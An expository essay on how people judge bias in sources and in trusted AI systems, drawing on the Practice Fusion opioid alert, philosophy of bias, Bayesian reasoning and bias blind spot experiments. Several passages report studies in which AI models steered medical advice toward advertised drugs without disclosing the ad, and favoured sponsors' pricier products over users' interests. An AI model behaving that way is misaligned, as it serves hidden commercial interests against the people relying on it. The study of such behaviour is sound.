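# How people judge bias in the reasoning of others, and whether they can detect it in an AI system they trust

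## What a biased source is, and what detecting one requires

People learn most of what they know from others, including doctors, newspapers, friends and, increasingly, chatbots. Some of these sources are biased, meaning that their claims depart consistently in one direction from the truth or some other standard of correctness. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked how well people can detect this. Here, a source is any person, outlet or machine that makes a claim, an adviser is a source that recommends something, and the judge is the person who must decide whether to accept the claim or recommendation. Bias is hardest to detect when the judge needs the source because they cannot work out the answer alone.

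Practice Fusion, a free program for keeping patients' records, was an adviser of this kind for American doctors. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) describes a pop-up that asked about the patient's level of pain, followed by a menu of treatments that ranged from a referral to a pain specialist to an opioid prescription. One click produced a treatment plan. The alert went off about 230 million times between 2016 and the spring of 2019, and in 2016 and 2017 it led to more than 700,000 "pain care plans", according to Laine and Doctor (2020).

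In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced, in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, that Practice Fusion had admitted soliciting nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Federal guidelines from 2016 recommended trying other treatments first and, if a patient needed an opioid, preferring the quick-acting kind. Both companies circulated these guidelines internally but left the recommendations out of the alert. A doctor looking at the alert's menu would have seen real treatments, any of which a patient in pain might need. The deal became public through a government investigation that had the companies' internal emails. The government also alleged thirteen similar deals with drug companies,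 on which no court has ruled.

Reliance is the degree to which a judge's decision follows what the source recommends, so a doctor who picked from that menu relied on it. Trust here means relying without checking. A doctor who took the program's suggestion only after looking up the guidelines relied on it without trusting it. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough attention to contrary information. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) contrasts it with the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people discount a machine's advice after seeing it make a few errors. A judge's prior belief is what they believed before hearing the source, and how strongly. Doctors could compare the menu with their own view only if they already had one, such as that colleagues prescribed too many opioids.

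### Bias and noise

It helps to write what a source reports as a sum:

report = truth + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from case to case, while noise is the part that varies and averages out over many cases. Suppose two dispatchers estimate in advance the time for each of five deliveries, and each delivery takes 100 minutes.

| | Five estimates (minutes) | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
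|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher A | 118, 119, 120, 121, 122 | 120 | +20 | 2 | 402 |
| Dispatcher B | 70, 90, 100, 110, 130 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures noise. Mean squared error, in the last column, is the average squared distance of the estimates from the truth. It equals the squared bias plus the variance, an identity that Hahn and Harris (2014) take from statistics in their review of how psychologists use the word "bias". Measured by mean squared error, the dispatchers are almost equally inaccurate.

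A and B would not look equally inaccurate to a customer who doesn't know how long the trip takes. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare this position to standing behind a shooting target, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. From there, anyone can see which team's shots are scattered, but not which team's shots land in the wrong place. Similarly, the customer would notice at once that B is erratic, and would probably assume that A is the one who knows the job. The average of B's five estimates is exactly right, while the average of A's is still 20 minutes off, and asking again has made the customer more confident in A's answer.

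A biased source can still be worth keeping. A third dispatcher whose estimates ran about 5 minutes high, with the same small variance as A's, would have a mean squared error of 27 and be far more useful than B. Hahn and Harris also set a fairly demanding standard for calling a bias harmful. The error has to hold on average and across a broad range of cases, and it has to lead to some loss; a single wrong answer meets none of these conditions.

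A source can sometimes be biased even when no single answer it gives is wrong. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment at Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, sometimes alone and sometimes with a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and in 47.6% with it. In four of the cases, they went from never choosing it to always choosing it. Often the ad moved the choice among treatments that were all appropriate, so a physician checking one answer would have found nothing to object to. The models still failed the standard that an ad should not affect the advice. The researchers could apply that standard because they had 258,559 responses to compare, from the same cases with and without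 the ad, whereas a patient has only one answer.

### Bias, ignorance and dishonesty

A source can mislead for reasons other than bias, and the different reasons call for different checks. The psychologist Laura Wallace uses the example of grandparents, whom most people consider honest. If a grandmother says that her grandson Johnny is the best soccer player around, Wallace told Courthouse News, "most people will smile politely but not believe her." Listeners correct for her bias toward Johnny, even though she is not lying and may know his playing well from watching every match. Experiments confirm that people treat bias and dishonesty as separate faults.

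Ignorance alone does not create bias. Someone who knows nothing about soccer might rate a player too high or too low, and such errors are random unless something pushes them one way. A liar knows the truth and says something else, which may well produce a bias, but an investigator can hope to expose the intent to deceive. A sincerely biased source has no such intent. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, reviews evidence that bias typically works without awareness or intent. Physicians, for example, recognise that gifts from drug companies sway other physicians but think that they themselves resist. Asking a source whether it is biased is therefore a poor test, even when the source answers honestly.

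With software, sincerity is a question about the people behind it. The people who sold the pain alert knew what it was for, but the program had no opinion to be sincere about. Its menu would have been just as biased if its designers had built it in good faith from a skewed set of guidelines.

### Five kinds of clue

A judge looking for bias can use five kinds of clue. Four come from *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considered their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. He treats credentials as a form of agreement by other experts, so both can be grouped under comparison with other sources. The fifth kind of clue is the judge's own opinion or knowledge. Goldman's novice has no usable opinion on the subject, but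 many judges do, or happen to know the right answer to some of the questions.

The most direct way to detect bias is to compare what the source said with a known right answer. People seldom consult a source about things they already know, so this method works mainly as a test, in which the judge asks about familiar matters first and extends the result to unfamiliar ones. That extension assumes that the bias is the same in both places, and a program biased only about pain treatment would pass every question about antibiotics. The judge also needs several answers, because a single error could be noise. And the "known" answer has to be right. If it is only the judge's opinion, a gap between judge and source could come from either of them, and a bias that they share would leave no gap.

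Goldman notes that a source's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to learn about. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. These percentages do not show which individual reports are slanted or, on their own, which group is nearer the truth. An interest indicates the likely direction of a bias but reveals little about its size. Above all, the judge has to know that the interest exists, and the secrecy of the Practice Fusion deal prevented that. Chatbots that carry advertising raise the same difficulty. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put language models in situations where the user's good conflicted with the company's revenue, and most of the models favoured the company in many of them. One model, Grok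 4.1 Fast, recommended a sponsored product that was almost twice as expensive 83% of the time, and a user who did not know about the sponsorship would see only a product recommendation.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, provided the answers can be checked later. He gives the example of a predicted solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which only an astronomer can assess in advance but anyone there can check on the day. Likewise, a person who could never diagnose a broken air conditioner can tell whether it runs after the repair. But a tally of right and wrong answers measures only accuracy, and dispatchers A and B would score about equally badly. To find bias, the judge must record which way the errors went. This is difficult with medical advice, because a doctor sees how a patient fared on the chosen treatment but never how the same patient would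 have fared on the others.

A judge can also weigh the source's reasons, but doing so directly requires understanding the evidence and how strongly it supports the conclusion, which a novice usually can't do. Goldman suggests judging them indirectly, by watching how experts answer each other. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes, and the opponent leaves hers unanswered, a listener may infer that she knows more, even if he can't assess any of the points. This method requires an opponent, and it can mislead, because a well-coached witness can seem better informed than a real expert. It also fails when the bias lies in what the source leaves out, because each stated reason may be good. In the Mount Sinai experiment, the models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a subset of their written answers.

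Comparing a source with others helps only to the extent that the sources are independent, as Goldman shows with a little probability. Suppose an expert accepts a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 80/20, or four, so a judge who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. If a second, equally reliable expert makes up his own mind and also accepts the claim, the odds are multiplied by four again, and confidence rises to 94%. But if he follows the first expert, and is just as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement multiplies the odds by one. Confidence then stays at 80%, however many such followers agree. Two experts who have never spoken can also lean the same way if they learned from the same teacher. Goldman regards a bias that runs through a whole field as more serious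 than an individual's financial interest, partly because outsiders find it hard to see. Similarly, a second chatbot provides a second opinion only to the extent that its errors have different causes from the first one's.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

A researcher needs two numbers to measure how well people detect bias, whichever clues they use. The table gives invented results for a judge who assessed 100 biased sources and 100 unbiased ones.

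| | Source is biased | Source is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls it biased | 70 | 20 |
| Judge calls it unbiased | 30 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of biased sources that the judge calls biased, here 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of unbiased sources that the judge calls biased, here 20%. The gap between the two rates shows that the judge can tell biased sources from unbiased ones.

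A study that shows people only biased sources has no right-hand column. It would still find a detection rate of 70%, but someone who calls 70 out of any 100 sources biased, regardless of what the sources say, would get the same score. Hahn and Harris describe the distinction using signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty. It separately measures how well the judge tells biased sources from fair ones and how much evidence the judge demands before saying "biased". Demanding less evidence raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, much as a doctor who refers more mammograms for follow-up finds more cancers and alarms more healthy women. A warning that makes people suspicious of an AI system can therefore raise the detection rate without improving anyone's ability to tell a biased system from a fair one.

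How much suspicion is sensible depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how common biased sources are. If only 50 sources in 1,000 are biased, the judge in the table catches 35 of them and wrongly accuses 190 of the other 950, so about five accusations in six are false. That might still be acceptable if missing a biased source would do enough harm.

A study of bias detection needs unbiased sources that resemble the biased ones in other respects, especially in how welcome their conclusions are to the judges. If every biased source argues for something the judges dislike, and every unbiased one for something they like, a judge who calls all unwelcome claims biased will get a perfect score.

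## Theory: when disagreement is evidence of bias

Experiments confirm that people often call a source biased because it keeps disagreeing with them. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that this is often reasonable, although it can look like a fallacy because the source may be right. In many disagreements, he thinks, a rational person has to regard the other side as biased, even without knowing how it reached its view. If he is right, people can legitimately use their own opinions as a clue to bias in others, but the clue is only as reliable as the opinion.

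### Bias as departure from a norm

Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. For example, the norm for a criminal court is a correct verdict. A court departs from it systematically if its verdicts are wrong because the judge believes that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty (review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse, 2023).

The definition covers objects as well as people. A weighted coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, but nobody criticises the coin, so Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the non-pejorative sense exists. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, resists the suggestion that every neutral use of the word is a misuse. The dispute makes little difference to someone who relies on a source, since a thermometer that reads two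 degrees high misleads its owner whether or not anybody is to blame.

Systematic errors that do not seem to be biases are harder to deal with. Kelly mentions systematic mistakes in long division. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a basketball referee who penalises the attacker whenever an attacker runs into a defender, even if the defender moved sideways into the attacker's path. He does this to both teams equally often. On Kelly's definition he is biased, but the reviewer finds it more natural to call him incompetent. Kelly defends his definition by saying that he wants to capture the notion that matters for theory, even if it departs from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks the departure is larger than that, because anyone who regularly commits the same logical fallacy would also count as biased. The broad definition still seems more useful for detecting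 bias, because the referee's errors all run against attackers and will not average out over many games.

The reviewer also challenges Kelly on misleading evidence, and thinks that people who once believed the sun goes round the earth were not biased, because they followed the evidence they had. Kelly appears to think they were biased, because their belief departed from the norm of truth. In a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he argues that a person's social environment can make them biased even if their own thinking works perfectly. Suppose a town's only newspaper reports every failure at the local hospital and none of its successes. Its readers will think too badly of the hospital, even though they may have reasoned quite well from what they read. If they did, examining their reasoning would not reveal the bias.

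Many biases also violate what Kelly calls symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. A college violates it by treating equally qualified applicants differently because of their race. A researcher can test for symmetry without knowing the right answer, as the Mount Sinai team did by giving models the same cases with and without an advertisement. But the basketball referee would pass a test that compared his calls for the two teams, even though those calls would still be wrong.

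### Why opinions about bias follow opinions about the subject

When the norm is truth, a judge needs some idea of the truth to say that a source departs from it. Kelly calls this the perspectival character of bias attributions. In the previous section's equation, report = truth + bias + noise, averaging out the noise leaves truth plus bias, so a judge's estimate of the truth also determines their estimate of the bias.

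Suppose a newspaper rates the performance of a city's mayor at 40 out of 100 every week. Two readers may read the same articles with equal care and still disagree about how the paper is biased. A reader who is sure that the mayor deserves 70 has to conclude that the paper is 30 points too harsh, while one who is sure that the mayor deserves 20 has to conclude that it is 20 points too kind.

The example also helps explain why accusations of bias so often provoke counter-accusations, a pattern Kelly (2023) addresses in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*. When the mayor's admirer complains about the paper, the critic thinks the admirer overrates the mayor by 50 points and judges newspapers accordingly, even if both are arguing in good faith.

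People are in an even worse position with their own biases. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. If the admirer compares her rating of the mayor with what she takes to be the truth, she will find no gap, even if she is badly biased, because her rating *is* what she takes to be the truth. Kelly argues that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to find one's own biases. *In Defense of Bias* grants that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

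### Does a charge of bias beg the question?

An argument begs the question when it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Suppose Ann believes a claim, H, and Ben denies it. Ann reasons that H is true, that Ben keeps denying H and similar claims, that he must therefore be biased, and that she can ignore his denial and go on believing H. Her argument begs the question because it starts by assuming H, which Ben disputes. Ben can make the same argument from the assumption that H is false and conclude that Ann is biased.

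Kelly and his critics agree that Ann would have a good reason to discount what Ben says if she had separate evidence against him, such as a payment from someone with an interest in the matter. They disagree about what she may do without such evidence. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether Ben then has as much reason to accuse Ann as she has to accuse him, in which case both should perhaps suspend judgment or become much less confident.

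Kelly replies that it can matter which of them is in fact unbiased. *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (Matheson, 2024) identifies two parallels that Kelly uses to support this. First, some question-begging reasoning seems permissible. For instance, people seem entitled to rely on their eyes, even though nobody can show that their eyesight is reliable without at some point using their senses. Second, two people can be in different positions even though everything looks the same to them. A traveller who sees a real oasis may know there is water ahead, while a traveller who sees a perfect mirage does not. If Ann is unbiased, she resembles the traveller who sees the real oasis.

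Matheson argues that both parallels face serious problems. He adds that Kelly gives too little weight to an intuition about what philosophers call the new evil demon. The demon deceives a person by giving him experiences that exactly match an ordinary person's. Most of the victim's beliefs about the world are false, yet he seems just as reasonable as the ordinary person. By the same reasoning, Ben could be biased and still be as reasonable as Ann.

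The *Notre Dame* reviewer uses a character named Truenorth to reach a similar conclusion. Truenorth has a reliable internal compass but no evidence of it. People blindfold him, spin him around and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times out of ten, but nobody tells him the results. The reviewer thinks Truenorth does not know he is pointing north, and that if he believes he is, he is no more rational than a lucky guesser. Ann may be in the same position if she is unbiased but has no evidence of it.

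David Christensen defends a stricter rule in *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, that Ann must assess Ben independently of her own initial reasoning about H. She could count it against Ben that he is drunk, but not that he denies H. Machuca is more sceptical. He argues that people have limited or inaccurate information about their own reliability and their opponents', so their trust in themselves can rarely justify favouring their own view.

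In *Bias Defended* (2024), Kelly argues that an unbiased believer will generally be better placed than a biased one to resist pressure from disagreement. This may well be true, but it gives Ann no way to tell whether she is the unbiased one. Kelly adds, as a "perhaps depressing note", that "the rich get richer". People with accurate views on a topic will tend to choose good sources and become more accurate still, while people with biased views will misjudge their sources and become less accurate.

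### How far suspicion should rise

Probability theory can be used to calculate how strongly a disagreement should count as evidence of bias. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is unbiased and a 20% chance that it is biased. An unbiased source gives the right answer 80% of the time, while a biased one says "not H" whatever the truth is. If the source says "not H", how strongly should the judge suspect bias?

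The answer depends on the judge's prior belief in H. The table compares a confident judge, who was 90% sure of H, with a doubtful judge, who was 10% sure. For each judge, it shows how many times in 1,000 such situations the source would say "not H".

| | Confident judge (90% sure of H) | Doubtful judge (10% sure of H) |
|---|---|---|
| Source biased, H true | 180 | 20 |
| Source biased, H false | 20 | 180 |
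| Source unbiased but mistaken, H true | 144 | 16 |
| Source unbiased and right, H false | 64 | 576 |
| All cases of "not H" | 408 | 792 |

In the confident judge's column, the source is biased in 200 of the 1,000 situations and says "not H" in all 200. Of the 800 situations in which the source is unbiased, this judge expects H to be true in 720, and the source wrongly denies it in a fifth of those, or 144. The judge expects H to be false in the other 80, and the source correctly denies it in four-fifths of those, or 64. That makes 408 denials, of which 200 come from a biased source, so the judge's probability of bias should rise from 20% to 200/408, or 49%. For the doubtful judge, it should rise only to 200/792, or 25%.

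The same calculation works for any prior belief p in H:

probability of bias = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × [0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)])

The part in square brackets is the chance that an unbiased source would say "not H". It is 0.26 for the confident judge and 0.74 for the doubtful one.

The two judges began with the same opinion of the source, heard the same answer and made no mistake. Yet one now thinks the source is about as likely as not to be biased, while the other has barely changed her mind. This supports Kelly's claim that views about bias should depend on views about the subject. It also means that when researchers find that people think worse of a source that contradicts them, they have not yet shown that those people made an error. They need further evidence to show biased assimilation, the habit of rating evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes.

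Even so, the confident judge should not simply dismiss the source. H is true in 180 + 144 = 324 of her 408 cases, so her belief in H should fall from 90% to 79%. It would have fallen to 69% if she had been certain that the source was unbiased. If she stayed at 90% because she found the source too suspect, she would be using her confidence in H twice, once to suspect the source of bias and again to reject its evidence against H.

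The calculation uses her confidence in H once, but under Christensen's rule she shouldn't use it at all. One simple way to follow the rule would be to assess the source as if H had a 50% chance of being true. Both judges would then agree that the probability that the source is biased is 33%.

Without such a rule, the judges' estimates of bias diverge as disagreements accumulate. Suppose the source then denies two more claims, unrelated to H, and each judge is as confident in them as in H. The confident judge's probability that the source is biased rises from 49% to 79% and then to 93%, while the doubtful judge's rises from 25% to 31% and then to 38%. The confident judge has probably caught a biased source if she has good grounds for her opinions, but if her confidence comes from her own bias, she may be almost certain that a fair source is biased. Her calculation is the same in both cases,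 so she cannot use it to distinguish them.

### The limit when source and judge share a bias

The doubtful judge has the opposite problem. She hears answers that she already expected, and if her expectations have the same slant as the source, she has little reason to suspect it. This is easiest to see with numerical estimates. Over many cases the noise averages out, which leaves:

source's average report = truth + source's bias

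judge's average estimate = truth + judge's bias

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the average gap between them:

gap = source's bias − judge's bias

The truth has dropped out. A judge who compares a source with their own opinion can learn only the difference between the two biases.

| Source's bias | Judge's bias | Gap | How the source looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | +20 | 20 too high, which is correct |
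| +20 | +20 | 0 | Unbiased |
| 0 | +20 | −20 | 20 too low |

Dispatcher A from the previous section estimated an average of 120 minutes for trips that take 100, and dispatcher B's estimates averaged 100. To a customer who also believes the trips take 120 minutes, A looks right and B looks 20 minutes too optimistic. If every dispatcher were like A or B, the customer would have a detection rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%.

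Asking the same dispatchers again would not help, because more answers only remove noise, and the gap above contains none. Asking more dispatchers might not help either. If every dispatcher in town overestimates by 20 minutes, they all agree with one another and with the customer, just as they would if the trips really took 120 minutes. To tell which is true, the customer needs a measure without the same bias, such as a stopwatch.

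A judge can acquire a bias from the source. Suppose a customer starts with the correct figure of 100 minutes but never times a trip. Each time A says 120, the customer moves halfway towards A's figure, to 110, then 115, then 117.5. The gap between their figures shrinks from 20 minutes to 10, then 5, then 2.5. The customer had the best chance of noticing A's bias before learning anything from A.

### The judge with no estimate of their own

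Many people consult a source because they have no estimate of their own to compare with the source's, like the novice in Goldman's paper. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and has to choose between two witnesses. Scientists who assess one another, however, can start from their own views of the subject.

In the example with H, a novice would start with a 50% probability for H. If she knows that any bias would push the source towards "not H", hearing "not H" should raise her probability of bias from 20% to 33%. But if she thinks a bias is equally likely to run in either direction, she expects a biased source to say "not H" half the time, just as often as an unbiased one. Her probability of bias then stays at 20%, and she has to look elsewhere for evidence of it.

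The philosopher John Hardwig calls a layperson's reliance on an expert necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because a novice who lacks those reasons can still have reasons to think they are good. Without knowing anything about the crime, a juror can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how well the witness sees. Goldman's clues, which include interests, credentials and track records, are meant to help a novice assess experts in the same way.

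Among these, a track record comes closest to the stopwatch, because novices can check some answers themselves once the outcome is known. Goldman adds that repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines. A few experts with proven records can also give novices reason to trust many others, because novices can reasonably infer that the people those experts trained have similar knowledge.

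However, the trainees may share their teachers' biases. Goldman suggests that a whole field could become biased if its researchers habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding.

Agreement among experts can still count as evidence when they are only partly independent. A second expert might check the first one's reasons for flaws he had missed, find none and then agree. Goldman argues that her agreement adds evidence because she might well have objected if the first expert had been wrong. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group of followers.

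In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general argument against it. He thinks the principle behind that argument, that agreement without independence adds nothing, is not always true, and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for instance, if followers choose their leaders with some skill, since a large following would then be evidence that a leader is reliable. This evidence would help a novice who knows how the followers chose, but not if they chose a leader for sharing their bias.

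Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Novices can check experts' track records in principle, and sometimes in practice, but a juror in a civil trial has no opportunity to collect them.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Goldman's novice is still deciding whom to believe, but someone who has used a source for years has usually stopped deciding. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one important kind of trust is an attitude of not questioning what a source says about a subject. A person with this attitude is disposed to accept the source's claims immediately and to turn away questions about whether to keep accepting them.

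In one of Nguyen's examples, a person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it, much like the doctor who looked up the guidelines first. On a pavement, the same person trusts the ground and thinks about something else. There is also a neutral state, which Nguyen calls non-trust. A person on an ordinary hiking path may walk for a while without checking the ground, but will start checking as soon as they notice a bump.

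Trust can still be reasonable. Nguyen thinks people have too little attention to question everything, and trust frees them to think about other things. Trust can also follow careful checking. He describes a method for training rock climbers in which beginners jump off the wall repeatedly until being caught by the rope bores them. They know from the start that modern ropes almost never break, but they stop worrying only after all that practice.

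Trust can also break down, but Nguyen says this takes a significantly stronger reason than would ordinarily count against believing the source. That makes bias hard to notice, because evidence of bias often comes in small pieces. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a source is biased, or odds of one to four, and each slightly odd answer should double those odds. After four odd answers, the odds are four to one, or an 80% chance of bias. A person in Nguyen's neutral state could reach 80% by taking each answer into account, but a person who trusts the source may find each one too minor to reopen the question and so stay at 20%.

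Nguyen gives the example of a friend who knows everything about films but has probably made a mistake about the cast of one of them. We can reasonably question that claim and still trust the friend about other films. This works well when the errors are random, but if they all favoured the same director, treating each one as an exception would hide the pattern.

So trust in Nguyen's sense removes some of the checks that Goldman's novice needs. A person can still look up credentials and financial interests before starting to trust a source, and news of a secret payment, like the one behind Practice Fusion's pain alert, may be shocking enough to end the trust. But someone has to keep comparing a source's answers with outcomes to see which way its errors lean, and a person who trusts the source has stopped doing that. They are also unlikely to ask a second source the same question. If they missed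 a bias at the start, they will probably go on missing it.

Believing that a source is biased *in general* is not enough to make a person resume these checks. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies how fallible memory is and admits that her own is fallible too. She still trusts her memory, in Nguyen's sense, as long as she acts without question on what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment. Similarly, a person might tell everyone that chatbots are biased and still act without question on each answer a chatbot gives them.

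People can trust a source and still check it if they do the two at different times, as a climber inspects a rope on the ground and forgets about it on the wall. They can also leave the checking to others. Nguyen describes accepting a trusted person's word as deferring to deliberation that happened elsewhere, but he warns that nobody can see how far such a chain extends. A patient relies on a doctor, who relies on researchers, who rely on statisticians and the makers of their instruments. If everyone in the chain trusts the next person, nobody may have checked. Whoever checks needs an outside standard, because long-time users who compare the source with their own opinions may be using opinions they got from it.

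Checking once is also less useful for software than for a rope. Nguyen points out that Google Search combines modules from thousands of researchers and institutions, many of which rely on further modules, and all of which can be revised at any time. Its basic workings could change without its users knowing. A user who tested it carefully last year may now be trusting a system that nobody they know has tested.

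## Experiments on how people judge bias in other people

In most experiments on this subject, participants rate how biased another person is after reading about a bias or about that person's opinion. The ratings show what makes people suspect bias. To tell whether the suspicion is correct, researchers also need to know how biased the person really was, which is much harder to establish.

### The bias blind spot

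Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) began *The Bias Blind Spot* with a survey of 24 Stanford students. The students read descriptions of eight biases, including biased assimilation and the self-serving habit of taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The researchers called the biases "tendencies" in the descriptions so that the word "bias" wouldn't put anyone off. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly), the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

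Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so the following year the researchers asked 30 students on the same course to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for the average classmate. If everyone had judged accurately, the two figures should have been about equal, because the students were rating the same group both times. As a group, they therefore rated themselves too favorably or their classmates too harshly, though the results don't show which students were wrong.

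The same survey also covered three failings that people can hardly help noticing in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a job will take). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, although the difference could have been due to chance. Perhaps people admit to the failings they can observe. A third survey, of 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport, tested this idea on sixteen biases. The travellers said they were less prone than others at the airport to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and about equally prone to the noticeable ones. But the biases that people seldom notice were mostly also the embarrassing ones, so vanity could also explain the result. Pronin and colleagues could not separate the two explanations and came to think that they reinforce each other, because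 someone who knows about a failing tries to get rid of it and, if that doesn't work, decides that it must be common and forgivable.

In another study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this. When asked how objective measures would rate them, only 19 of the 79 said less favourably than they had rated themselves. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. Even if 46 of the 91 students, about half, really were better than average, at least 14 of those 60 were mistaken.

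In the last study, participants had a chance to detect a real bias in another person. Forty students, in pairs, took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, matching photographs of people with those people's self-descriptions. The scores were invented. One student in each pair, chosen at random, was told they had done better than most Stanford students, and the other was told they had done worse. Both then rated the test's validity from 1 to 7. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid. In those pairs, the average rating was 4.53 among high scorers and 2.13 among low scorers. Because the scores were assigned at random, a difference this consistent suggests that the scores caused it.

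The students then read about the self-serving bias and looked at both sets of scores and ratings. In those 15 pairs, they thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 out of 7) more than their own (3.57). Nearly all of this difference came from students with high scores, who rated their partner's bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. Students with low scores saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partner.

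In every pair, however, the two students' scores biased them in opposite directions. Pronin and colleagues regretted not having a condition in which one student who had failed assessed another. Those students would have shared a bias, and if people judge others by comparison with their own opinions, each would probably have found the other's complaints about the test reasonable.

These samples were small, but the main finding has held up in larger ones. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the class survey and the better-than-average study with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after publishing their plans. The blind spot was about one standard deviation, slightly larger than in the original. Unlike the Stanford students, these participants also claimed to procrastinate less than others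 and to have fewer of the other noticeable failings, though that gap was about a third the size of the blind spot. The original survey was probably too small to detect it. A review, *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, reports that the blind spot begins in childhood and appears among people making decisions in medicine, law and investing.

### Introspection and behaviour

The leading explanation of the blind spot is that people look for their own biases by introspection and for other people's in behaviour. Carey Morewedge, who studies judgment at Boston University, illustrates this in the university's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* with a conference panel whose speakers are all men. The organiser remembers no thoughts about gender and concludes that it had nothing to do with the choice of speakers. An audience member, who sees only the list of speakers,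 is more likely to suspect bias. Since most biases work without awareness, the organiser finds nothing by introspection and mistakes this for evidence of fairness. Psychologists call this misplaced confidence in introspection the introspection illusion.

In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross trace the bias blind spot partly to the fact that other people's judgments sometimes differ from one's own. These differences also give people a reason to look for bias in others, but nothing similar prompts them to look for it in themselves.

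Pronin and Kugler (2007) tested whether people overlook their own biases because they trust introspection. When assessing their own bias, participants reported relying more on getting "inside my head" than on how people generally behave, and they reported the opposite when assessing other people's. In another experiment, Pronin and Kugler taught participants how much of human judgment happens outside awareness. Those participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others, which is good evidence that trust in introspection helps to cause the blind spot.

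However, people find it easier to admit to a bias than to correct it. *I AM Being Fair* describes experiments in which researchers led participants to favour one side of a personal conflict out of liking for one of the people involved. The participants denied that liking had influenced them. In a further experiment, participants failed to correct for this bias even after reading an explanation of it and a request to do so.

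In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) compared the introspection account with two alternatives in studies of 1,057 people in Canada and the United States. One alternative is that people who claim to be less biased really are. People who scored higher on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots, but the researchers found little sign that this was because they were less prone to the biases in question.

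The evidence for the introspection account was only a little stronger. Participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection, even when judging themselves (4.67 versus 4.38 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.80 versus 4.35 when judging others). The difference between self and others was in the predicted direction, but it was small and explained about 1% of the variation in people's blind spots.

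Mandel and colleagues favour a more mundane explanation, based on how the questionnaires are worded. Researchers typically tell participants that people show a certain bias, then ask whether the average person shows it. Participants who answer "yes" may only be repeating what they were just told, and that statement implies much less about themselves in particular. As this explanation predicts, about three-quarters of participants in the first experiment rated others above the middle of the scale, only half rated themselves above it, and the self-ratings varied more.

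This evidence is indirect, because the same pattern would appear if people sincerely believed that others were more biased. A better test would vary the questionnaire's wording. Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" between their first and second surveys, partly to remove this pressure, and the blind spot shrank. But they also replaced the average American with a classmate, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The conversational account also doesn't easily explain the results of the social intelligence test, where students judged a particular partner whose score and opinion they could see.

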